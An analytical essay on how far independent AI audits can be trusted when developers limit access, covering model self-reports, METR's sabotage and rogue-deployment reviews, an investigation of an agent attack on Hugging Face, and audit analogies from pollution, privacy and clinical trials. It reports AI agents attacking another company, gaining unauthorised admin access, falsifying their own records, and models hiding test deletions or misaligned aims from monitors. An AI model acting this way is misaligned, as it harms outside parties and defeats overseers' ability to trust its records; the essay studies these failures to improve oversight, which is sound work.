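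Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. When asked, the model outputs "I have no hidden aims" 99% of the time if it has none and, because of its training, 98% of the time if it has one. After getting this answer, the evaluator should lower the estimate only to 9.9%. Repeating the question would not help if the model always answers from the same training.

To interpret a model's statement about itself, an evaluator first needs training records, which would show whether the statement or something close to it was in the training data and how the company scored different answers. Earlier checkpoints would show how the model's answer changed during training. Long would like companies to report how models' self-reports differ before and after particular training stages. An evaluator who wants to publish the earlier answers may need the company's permission,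 since the output of unreleased versions is often confidential.

The evaluator also needs evidence of the model's behaviour besides the model's own account. Suppose an early checkpoint of the coding model admits most of its deletions when asked, and a later one denies them. If both delete a test in one job out of fifty, according to the command logs, training changed the model's reports but not how often it deletes tests. If the later checkpoint has stopped deleting tests, its denial deserves more trust, though the evaluator still has to consider whether the model has only learned to recognise when it is being evaluated.

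### The interviews with Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Eleos interviewed an intermediate snapshot of Claude Opus 4 at length before the model's release, and later checked its findings on the final version. Anthropic's account of the assessment describes interviews but does not mention access to training records or the model's internals.

Claude readily used the language of experience, such as "I feel satisfied", but said that it did not know whether it was conscious. It rated its welfare, if it had any, as positive. When Eleos asked whether it agreed to its own release, Claude often set conditions that depended on how Eleos put the question. It asked for welfare tests and independent representation if the interviewer mentioned AI welfare, and otherwise for things like better accuracy and protection for users.

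Small changes in the prompt altered Claude's answers even more. It could claim that it was a person and that others were denying this, or dismiss the idea and call itself a pattern-matching system. An evaluator who had used only one of these prompts would have got a clear but worthless answer. The example also shows that a dramatic confession is not reliable just because the company would not have wanted the model to make it.

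Eleos said it was unclear whether models can make genuine self-reports about their internal states. *Not a Self-Report* (Parker, 2026) notes that Eleos later published a post titled "Why Model Self-Reports Are Insufficient — and Why We Studied Them Anyway". Anthropic had a similar doubt, because it had trained Claude to be helpful, not to report accurately on itself. Both organisations emphasised that nobody should take the evidence at face value, according to NYU's announcement of a discussion with them (NYU, 2025). Eleos still saw some value in the interviews, because consistent and spontaneous expressions of distress would have worried it, and Long considers self-reports a reasonable place to start.

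Anthropic separately tested what Claude chose to do by having it pick and complete one task from each of a series of pairs, then ranking the tasks by its choices. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% ranked below doing nothing or ending the conversation, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. This fits Claude's stated dislike of causing harm, but the same training could have produced both the choices and the statements, so their agreement does not show that Claude was observing anything within itself. Another 2025 study, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, used a more demanding test. It let models move around a virtual environment and added costs and rewards to see whether their choices still matched their stated preferences. The results were "promising but nuanced".

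### Research on self-reports in 2026

Later Claude models gave steadier answers. Eleos found Claude Mythos Preview significantly less suggestible about welfare than Opus 4, according to *Eleos AI Research*, a page in an online summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic ran about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of that model's situation. In 83% of them, the model warned that its self-reports might be unreliable, according to *Section 5*, another page of the summary. Claude Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

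Consistent answers are easier to study, but training can make a model consistently wrong. A model's warnings that it is unreliable are also self-reports, and training may have produced them too. Even if a model calls itself unreliable 97% of the time, that figure does not show how often it is wrong.

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a model's self-reports only when they know the right answer. Long described an experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic knew the answer because he had created it. Lindsey recorded the internal activity that distinguishes talk about a concept, such as bread, from talk about other things. He then added that activity to the model's processing and immediately asked whether he had inserted a concept, and which one. The model had to reply before it wrote anything about bread, so it could not get the answer by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did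 best and beat chance, but they made mistakes. Models also described their experience of the inserted concept, but nobody could verify those descriptions.

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, by Konrad, shows how such tests can go wrong. Konrad altered the internal activity of three open models and asked them to report on states that resemble emotions. When the prompt included example answers from the wrong source, the models' reports moved towards those examples. Questions that explicitly tied the report to the mechanism reduced the effect. A model could therefore score well because the prompt hinted at the answer. Konrad recommends varying the examples while keeping the internal change the same.

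Other work supports a limited use of self-reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Kang, Gould and colleagues, 2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help people or other models predict those models' behaviour. This is compatible with Konrad's result, because an explanation can help with prediction without accurately describing what happened inside the model. Long mentions an earlier experiment by Felix Binder and others in which models, after training, predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, which at least suggests that they had some private knowledge of themselves.

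*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) avoids self-reports because a model can draw convincing statements about itself from its training text. Ackerman instead borrows methods from research on animals, which cannot describe their thoughts, and reports limited signs that models can monitor and control their internal states. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) recommends designing questionnaires for particular tasks and behaviours and checking them across different contexts.

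In the invented case, an evaluator could ask the coding model how often it deletes tests and compare its estimate with the logs. If it were right about a hundred such habits, its estimate of the next one would deserve some trust. That record would give much less reason to trust its denial of hidden aims, because a model with a hidden aim could be accurate about everything else. Long has a similar worry about consciousness, since a model that can predict whether it will pick an odd or even number may still be unable to report whether it feels anything.

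### The least access that could test each claim

In the table, a test means a fair chance of finding evidence against the claim. Passing it would not prove the claim true.

| Claim | Least access that could test it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | Queries, with safety filters off | Whether better tools or fine-tuning would change the result |
| This checkpoint reports failed tests honestly on a stated kind of job | Answers and command logs from the evaluator's own test jobs | Other versions, other jobs and real use |
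| The model does not knowingly give false answers | Unedited reasoning traces, for questions with known answers | Anything the model did not write down |
| The model behaves no better when it suspects a test | The ability to edit reasoning traces or suppress internal patterns | Suspicion that the tools do not detect |
| A habit did not begin in a particular stage of training | Checkpoints from before and after that stage | What caused the habit |
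| Training did not reward concealment | Records of training attempts with their scores | Attempts that concealed something too well for the evaluator to notice |
| The model did not mislead staff last summer | That summer's logs of internal use, including unflagged records | Actions that left no trace |
| The model can report on its internal states | The ability to change those states and vary the prompt | States that nobody knows how to produce or measure |
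| "I have no hidden aims" | Training records, checkpoints, internals and independent evidence of behaviour | Whether any aim escaped all four |
| "This model does not deceive" | All of the above, for every version in use | Situations that have not yet arisen |

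## What happened in AI reviews carried out under such limits?

METR usually explains in its reviews what the developer withheld and how much that mattered, so they are a useful record of how contractual limits work in practice. But they are a skewed sample, because if a developer had used an approval right to block a review, the public would probably never have heard of it. Also, the only account of what happened between METR and a company during a review is often METR's own.

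### Anthropic's sabotage report of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report in which it argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR spent about ten weeks examining that argument for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered nine routes to sabotage, such as a model interfering with safety research or with the training data of its successors.

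METR read both the full report and the version Anthropic meant to publish. Anthropic also asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and most concerned technical details of how the company trains its models and filters their training data. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. Only two kinds of redacted information mattered to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and details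 about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

Anthropic's case depended partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than its predecessors, so METR recommended that the public version summarise the evidence for this. Readers of the final version learned only that METR had received an estimate and some details of the differences between the two models. Both stayed redacted, which METR considered appropriate. METR took the estimate on trust because it could not check it directly, and readers had to rely on METR's judgement of it.

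A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the text. METR thought the review was reasonable because METR had seen sensitive material, and it understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaks rather than approve conclusions.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought parts of the argument were overconfident. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version, released after Anthropic had corrected many of the problems, lists three and nine. The exchange improved the risk report, but it also means readers see a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first submitted.

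### Facts that the developer has to confirm

Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions about the model that METR wanted to rely on but could not easily test. For example, METR asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform, and whether METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's best performance.

OpenAI had completed a similar checklist for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 earlier that year, and METR summarised it in its report. OpenAI supplied information that METR could not check, and it also reviewed and approved the report before publication. The checklist at least let readers see which conclusions depended on that information.

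Anthropic's checklist shows how such a statement can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. One item concerned training pressure on the model's reasoning traces. If a company penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour in its traces, the model may stop writing about it but continue to misbehave. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible.

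Anthropic revised parts of its report as a result, and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The correction is also relevant to METR's main disagreement with the report. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned not to put misaligned aims into words, though it considered this unlikely. If the model had learned this, the absence of such aims from its reasoning traces would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR judged the overall risk to be low partly because the model's abilities were limited.

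METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately, a much freer arrangement than Apollo had at OpenAI. But METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this is weak evidence because one employee is unlikely to know about every item on the list.

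METR published the questions on the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. Readers can see what METR wanted to assume about the model, but for most items they cannot see whether Anthropic confirmed or qualified the assumption.

### A critical review in May 2026

In its 8 May review, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, but METR did not find that the risk was high. A reviewer can show that an argument has a gap without knowing whether the missing evidence would be reassuring. So if a company keeps some evidence confidential, an outsider may find it easier to call the company's conclusion unsupported than to endorse it.

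Anthropic kept working with METR after the criticism. METR published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, and received its employee-like access in October. This is evidence against the idea that critical evaluators always lose access, though it involves only one company and an evaluator with an unusually strong reputation. METR could not have known in May how Anthropic would react.

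### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. According to METR, each company provided access to its most capable internal model at the time, with unedited reasoning traces. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on negotiating the agreements, says the companies also supplied non-public information about their control measures and their models' capabilities and alignment.

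According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. This finding was unflattering to the four companies, but their agreements with METR gave them no right to approve the industry-wide report.

The companies controlled some of the evidence. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence in it, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's summary. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it disclosed in the public report.

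Readers mainly lose detail about individual companies. A conclusion about "AI companies" is useful to a legislator deciding whether the industry needs rules, but a business choosing between Google's agents and Meta's would learn more from the private reports, which could show whether one company had much weaker controls than the others.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first one could provide basic facts sooner.

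The next day, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, with two days on site. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resembled ones in METR's proposal. The agreement left out other questions from the proposal, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. OpenAI published its own report on the incident on the same day as the investigators' report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

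OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents used to communicate on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account support the end date. OpenAI disclosed elsewhere that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the review's scope.

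Excluding the later period also weakened the evidence about the earlier one. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the system that editing or deleting messages was relatively feasible. METR and Redwood thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. They had no transcripts from those last days to check.

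### How two days became six

The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August, the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records. They also offered to continue with the records they already had, provided that the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling a complete set would take substantially longer, and it invited the reviewers back for 5 and 6 August.

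During that visit, the investigators found a way to measure how incomplete the transcripts were. If the set were complete, most messages on the board should be traceable to an agent in it. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

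OpenAI ran a larger test than the investigators had and confirmed that its own selection left out most of the attack. It invited them back again for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search that it explained to them. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed that agents in the set had written six of the other seven. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week of the attack.

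The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records. On that visit they could also put the agents' joint projects in order for the first time. After the second visit, they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. A report based on the planned two days would have been more tentative and would have missed the falsified records, which matter to anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence.

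The investigators could ask OpenAI for additional datasets but could not search its systems themselves. They got the fuller set because they measured what was missing and OpenAI decided to provide it. OpenAI could have ended the work on 31 July and still kept to the original plan.

Even six days was too little time for people to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators ran twelve searches of all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

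GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no specific sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They wrote that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but that no human could have covered the material in six days.

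### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. The company had agreed at the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, and the two sides worked out wording to describe individual redactions. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

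The report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted no additional information important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted". Important information can therefore still be missing, as long as the text marks the omission. One marked redaction removed information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the attack. The investigators say it was a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, but to judge whether other models might behave the same way, a reader would need to know how its training differed from theirs.

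OpenAI also limited quotations. The private version of the report contained more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning traces, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, on intellectual property grounds. The investigators chose the 30 they thought most important, paraphrased some of the others, and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

Exact wording matters here because two of the agreed questions were about what the agents were thinking and whether they tried to hide their actions. Much of the agents' reasoning is clipped and ambiguous. The investigators left out one passage because they were unsure what it meant and feared that a paraphrase would make it seem they understood it better than they did. If they could have quoted it, readers could have seen the ambiguity.

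### Drafting with future invitations in mind

OpenAI sent comments on several drafts between 2 and 24 August. Some comments addressed matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They do not say which passages they changed for which reason.

The reviewers admit in a footnote that concern about deterring future invitations affected their drafting, editing and redaction, and explain that METR's work relies on strong relationships with AI companies. Reuters drew attention to the admission in October, while evaluators were negotiating the terms of the embedded programmes.

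The investigators nevertheless stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when they asked, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Their praise is understandable, since OpenAI had let outsiders into an investigation that was still under way and had tripled their time on site.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the concern about future invitations changed the report, because nobody has published the earlier drafts. Even if the facts stay the same, an alarming finding attracts less attention if it moves from the summary to page 60. Still, the published report is fairly blunt. It states near the beginning that about 700 agents took part in an attack on another company, and it devotes several pages to the weaknesses of the investigators' own evidence. The investigators also disclosed the conflict themselves,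 which gave readers a reason for caution they would not otherwise have had.

One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive conditions and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash in the United States. The comparison is useful because the board does not rely on airlines to invite it back. The commenter added that if companies would not offer these terms, legislators should consider requiring them after sufficiently severe incidents.

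### The monitoring review of summer 2026

METR and Redwood agreed to tighter publication terms for another OpenAI review, a pilot study of the company's internal monitoring that ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. CNA reported that they could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

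According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, the evaluators said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring system fully transparent to the public. A company has good reason to keep the details of its defences private. But under these terms the evaluators could not tell readers, on their own authority, whether the summary omitted anything important, although they had done so in the Hugging Face report. The same company and two evaluators had agreed to both sets of terms within weeks, so a general policy or a lack of trust cannot explain the difference.

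### The reviews compared

| Review | What the developer asked or agreed to | What it withheld | What the reviewers could publish | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Whether the report's argument and redactions were sound | Checklist answers and some technical details, from the public only | Their full review, after a confidentiality check that changed nothing | Small, but readers must trust METR on the compute estimate |
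| Anthropic's February report, May 2026 | Whether one section supported its claim | Some supporting material, from the public | A finding that the support was inadequate | Did not prevent a critical verdict |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Whether agents inside four companies might deliberately cause harm | Non-public evidence that a company did not approve | An industry-wide report without company approval | Less detail about individual companies |
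| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Seven questions about one attack | Earlier and later events, the main model, and at first most of the transcripts | A full report with redactions, most of them described | Little on causes; findings on the attack changed as data arrived |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot, October 2026 | How well the monitoring system worked | The 61-page report, from the public | A broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions | Readers cannot judge |

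## Do limits set by the examined party make an audit less credible?

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem, such as the invented coding model's hidden test deletions. Suppose also that an audit with full access would find an existing problem 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the problem, and the audit would catch 160 of them and miss 40. The 800 models without the problem would all pass. So 40 of the 840 clean reports would be wrong, and a clean report would lower readers' estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to about 4.8%.

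The general formula is:

chance of a problem after a clean report = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Here p is the chance before the audit, and d is the detection rate, the chance that the audit finds a problem that exists.

Now suppose the contract lets the auditor see only 40% of the evidence, and all the signs of the problem are in one place. If the 40% is selected at random, the detection rate falls from 80% to 32% (40% of 80%). If the company steers the scope away from the problem, the rate might fall to 8%.

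| Scope of the audit | Detection rate | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 80% | 4.8% |
| A random 40% of the evidence | 32% | 14.5% |
| Steered away from the problem | 8% | 18.7% |

A clean report from the steered audit should barely change anyone's mind, even though the evaluators might read as many transcripts and spend as many weeks on it as they would on the random selection. The number of transcripts or working days is therefore a poor guide to an audit's value unless readers also know how the transcripts were chosen.

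The formula is a simplification. Nobody knows the true detection rate of an honesty audit, although evaluators can estimate it by planting problems and counting how many they find. If a problem leaves traces in many places, evaluators might detect it almost as reliably from a random 40% of the logs as from all of them. The formula also ignores false alarms and covers only one problem, which either exists or does not, while real audits find problems of different sizes.

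The formula also assumes that the audit's scope doesn't depend on whether there is a problem. A company that knows about a problem may be more inclined to limit the audit, in which case the limit is itself a reason to worry. Finally, the formula assumes that evaluators report what they find, which may depend on who chooses and pays them.

### Payment: the pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their auditor. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

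The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory under the new rules and paid all these auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at some of those factories without warning the auditors.

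Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. In the repeat readings, 59% did. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' figures, about 73%, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors probably often skipped measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000.

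The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones, so better auditors do not explain the change in reporting. Factories responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest factories. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the legal limit, but only 14% of the repeat readings fell there.

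The experiment cannot show how much of this improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers to an auditor even if someone checked the readings. By that reasoning, METR's refusal to take fees removes only part of the problem, because developers still decide who may audit them.

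Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. This comes closer to testing the effect of payment alone, but nobody assigned the agencies at random, and they may have differed in other ways.

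AI audits are harder to check and enforce than the pollution audits in Gujarat. There, a second team could take the same reading at the same chimney about ten days later. A second AI evaluator could repeat a fifth of the first one's test jobs, but only if the developer kept the same model available, and no instrument measures how serious a deception is. Gujarat could also close a factory that skipped its audit, or cut off its water and electricity. Most AI developers can still go without an audit, so a developer randomly assigned a strict evaluator might leave the scheme.

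Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also publish a small number of widely read reports under their own names, so a false report would probably harm them more than it harmed an auditor in Gujarat. The size of the effect in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to its size in AI audits. But the effect is probably in the same direction, particularly for an evaluator such as Faculty, whose parent company receives both a fee and other business from the developer.

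### Scope: Facebook's privacy programme

Nobody in Gujarat restricted what the auditors could measure. The accounting firm PwC faced a different problem when it assessed Facebook, because Facebook had helped define what counted as success.

A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years. PwC's assessment for the two years to 11 February 2017 became public in redacted form in 2018, after the privacy group EPIC asked for it under freedom of information law. PwC (2018) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' information.

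By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the personal data of 87 million users (EPIC, 2018). EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates the harvesting to between 2014 and 2016, so much of it happened during the period PwC assessed.

PwC examined "Management's Assertion", a statement by Facebook's managers about their own programme, using "Company-specific criteria". An assessor in that position can correctly conclude that a programme works as its managers describe it, even if the description omits the most important risk. As well as reading documents, PwC conducted interviews and attached a summary of them. But more interviews would not have helped much if the criteria did not cover what outsiders did with the data.

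The case is an imperfect test of the criteria, however. Facebook had learned of the breach in late 2015, but according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK*, it was not known whether PwC had heard about it. If Facebook did not tell PwC, the main failure was missing evidence, but if PwC knew, either the criteria or its own judgement was too weak. PwC declined to comment on the assessment when Reuters asked, according to The Express Tribune's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period*.

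The case shows that an assessment ordered by a regulator and carried out by one of the world's largest accounting firms can give a clean result during a major breach. It cannot show how often such assessments fail, because it is famous for going wrong, and assessments that miss nothing do not make the news. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 may have a similar weakness, because AI developers will write most of the framework that auditors check.

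### Scope: HireVue's hiring software

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. It hired a consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), to examine the software for bias, which ORCAA did in April and May 2020. The audit covered only ready-made tests for early-career candidates and left out the custom tests that HireVue designs for particular employers.

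An audit with a narrow scope can still reveal problems. The consultancy ORCAA says in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that it encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of video answers for a human to score because they seemed to contain too little. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue then changed how it scored such answers, which closed the gap.

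The scope still left large questions open. ORCAA checked whether the software scored candidates as trained human reviewers would have, and whether it did so fairly. These checks do not establish whether high scorers turned out to be better employees. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes HireVue had made, and about data security, which was outside ORCAA's expertise.

ORCAA's access was also limited. According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), ORCAA worked from documents, interviews and using the platform as a candidate would. Another team, which audited the hiring company pymetrics, examined the code. Interviews can reveal concerns that an auditor wouldn't find in code, but they can miss faults in the code that nobody thought to mention.

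ORCAA described most of these limits on the first two pages of its report and stated that the audit was not comprehensive. It added that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its press release, HireVue (2021) accurately quoted the finding that its tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But it also called the audited case "a representative use case", which contradicted ORCAA's report.

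Several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit, according to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021). HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had published the report. The reply was partly fair, since critics could find the contradiction only because they could read both HireVue's account and the report. An AI developer that published its own summary but kept the evaluator's report private could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

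### Publication: sponsors' rights over clinical trials

A company's right to block a report affects an audit's credibility differently from a narrow scope. If the evaluator had full access and the company could not alter the text, a published clean report is as credible as any other, provided readers know how many audits took place. Suppose the company hires three evaluators, each with an 80% detection rate and no false alarms, and publishes one clean report if it receives any. If the model has the problem, there is a 49% chance that at least one evaluator will miss it, assuming their errors are independent. A reader who initially put the chance of a problem at 20% and knows of only one audit would lower it to 4.8%, when it should be about 10.9%.

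Medicine has the best records of such rights, because drug companies often pay university doctors to run trials and then keep some control over the papers. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company a right to reject papers or at least to review them. The researchers combined the two rights because the wording was often too vague to separate them, so the 86% includes some protocols that let the company comment on a paper but not stop it.

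Readers of medical journals seldom learned of these terms. The researchers found journal articles for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of those articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. In another 25, the authors' statement suggested they were unrestricted, but 18 of those trials had a restriction in the protocol. Some authors may have obtained better terms after the committee approved the protocol. Even so, an author's assurance of independence was weak evidence unless someone could check it against the contract.

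The study gives only weak evidence that companies used these rights to bury results. Of the trials with a restriction, 61% led to a journal article (240 of 393), compared with 72% of unrestricted trials (28 of 39). With so few unrestricted trials, chance could easily explain the difference. Trials sponsored by companies and by doctors also led to journal articles at the same rate, 60%, although every trial in the study had some industry support. These figures cannot show whether a company made an author tone down a conclusion.

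Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, obtained documents for a later Danish sample of 42 trials, approved in 2012 and 2013. Companies had restricted publication in 30 of them, including 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored. In half of the 42 trials the company could delay a paper, and in 31% the doctors had to comply with its comments. No patient consent form mentioned the restrictions. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not share their detailed data.

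Clauses that let a sponsor block publication still exist in clinical trials. The protocol for a trial of a back pain treatment, *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, published in June 2026, prohibits anyone from publishing results without the sponsor's written consent, while the sponsor may publish them at its sole discretion. The protocol for a trial of brain surgery, *PrImary decompressive Craniectomy in AneurySmal Subarachnoid hemOrrhage (PICASSO) trial*, instead requires the parties to agree before anyone publishes, but no party has a veto or may refuse without good reason.

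The back-pain clause closely resembles OpenAI's 2025 contract language, so medicine is a fairly good guide to how such terms are written. It is less useful for judging how often AI developers withhold unfavourable results. Medical researchers could compare articles with the protocols that ethics committees had kept on file. No such archive exists for AI audits, and OpenAI's 2025 terms made the contract confidential, so an outsider would have almost no data for repeating the medical studies on AI.

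### Are limits harmless if evaluators disclose them?

Apollo Research and some other evaluators now have a right to tell the public what they could not examine or publish. Such disclosure reduces the harm done by a developer's limits but does not remove it. In the calculation above, a reader who mistook the steered audit for a full one would put the chance of a problem at 4.8%, while one who knew about the steering would put it at 18.7%. Disclosure prevents that mistake, but the better-informed reader has still learned almost nothing about the model, and only more access could change that.

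Economists make the more ambitious argument that disclosure can make companies unwilling to hide things. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so does best to state the true number.

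Grossman shows that even a monopolist cannot profit from silence if buyers reason this way. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives a more everyday example, a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. By the same logic, a careful customer would ask what other charts the salesman could have brought.

To apply the argument to AI audits, suppose four developers have coding models that delete failing tests in 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of long jobs. Customers know these four rates but not which developer has which. If all four stay silent, customers assume each has the average rate of 2%, so the developer at 0% gains by letting an evaluator publish its rate. Customers then assume the average of the other three, 2.7%, so the developer at 1% gains by publishing too. The average of the last two is 3.5%, so the developer at 2% also publishes. Only the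 worst developer stays silent, and customers can work out that its rate is 5%.

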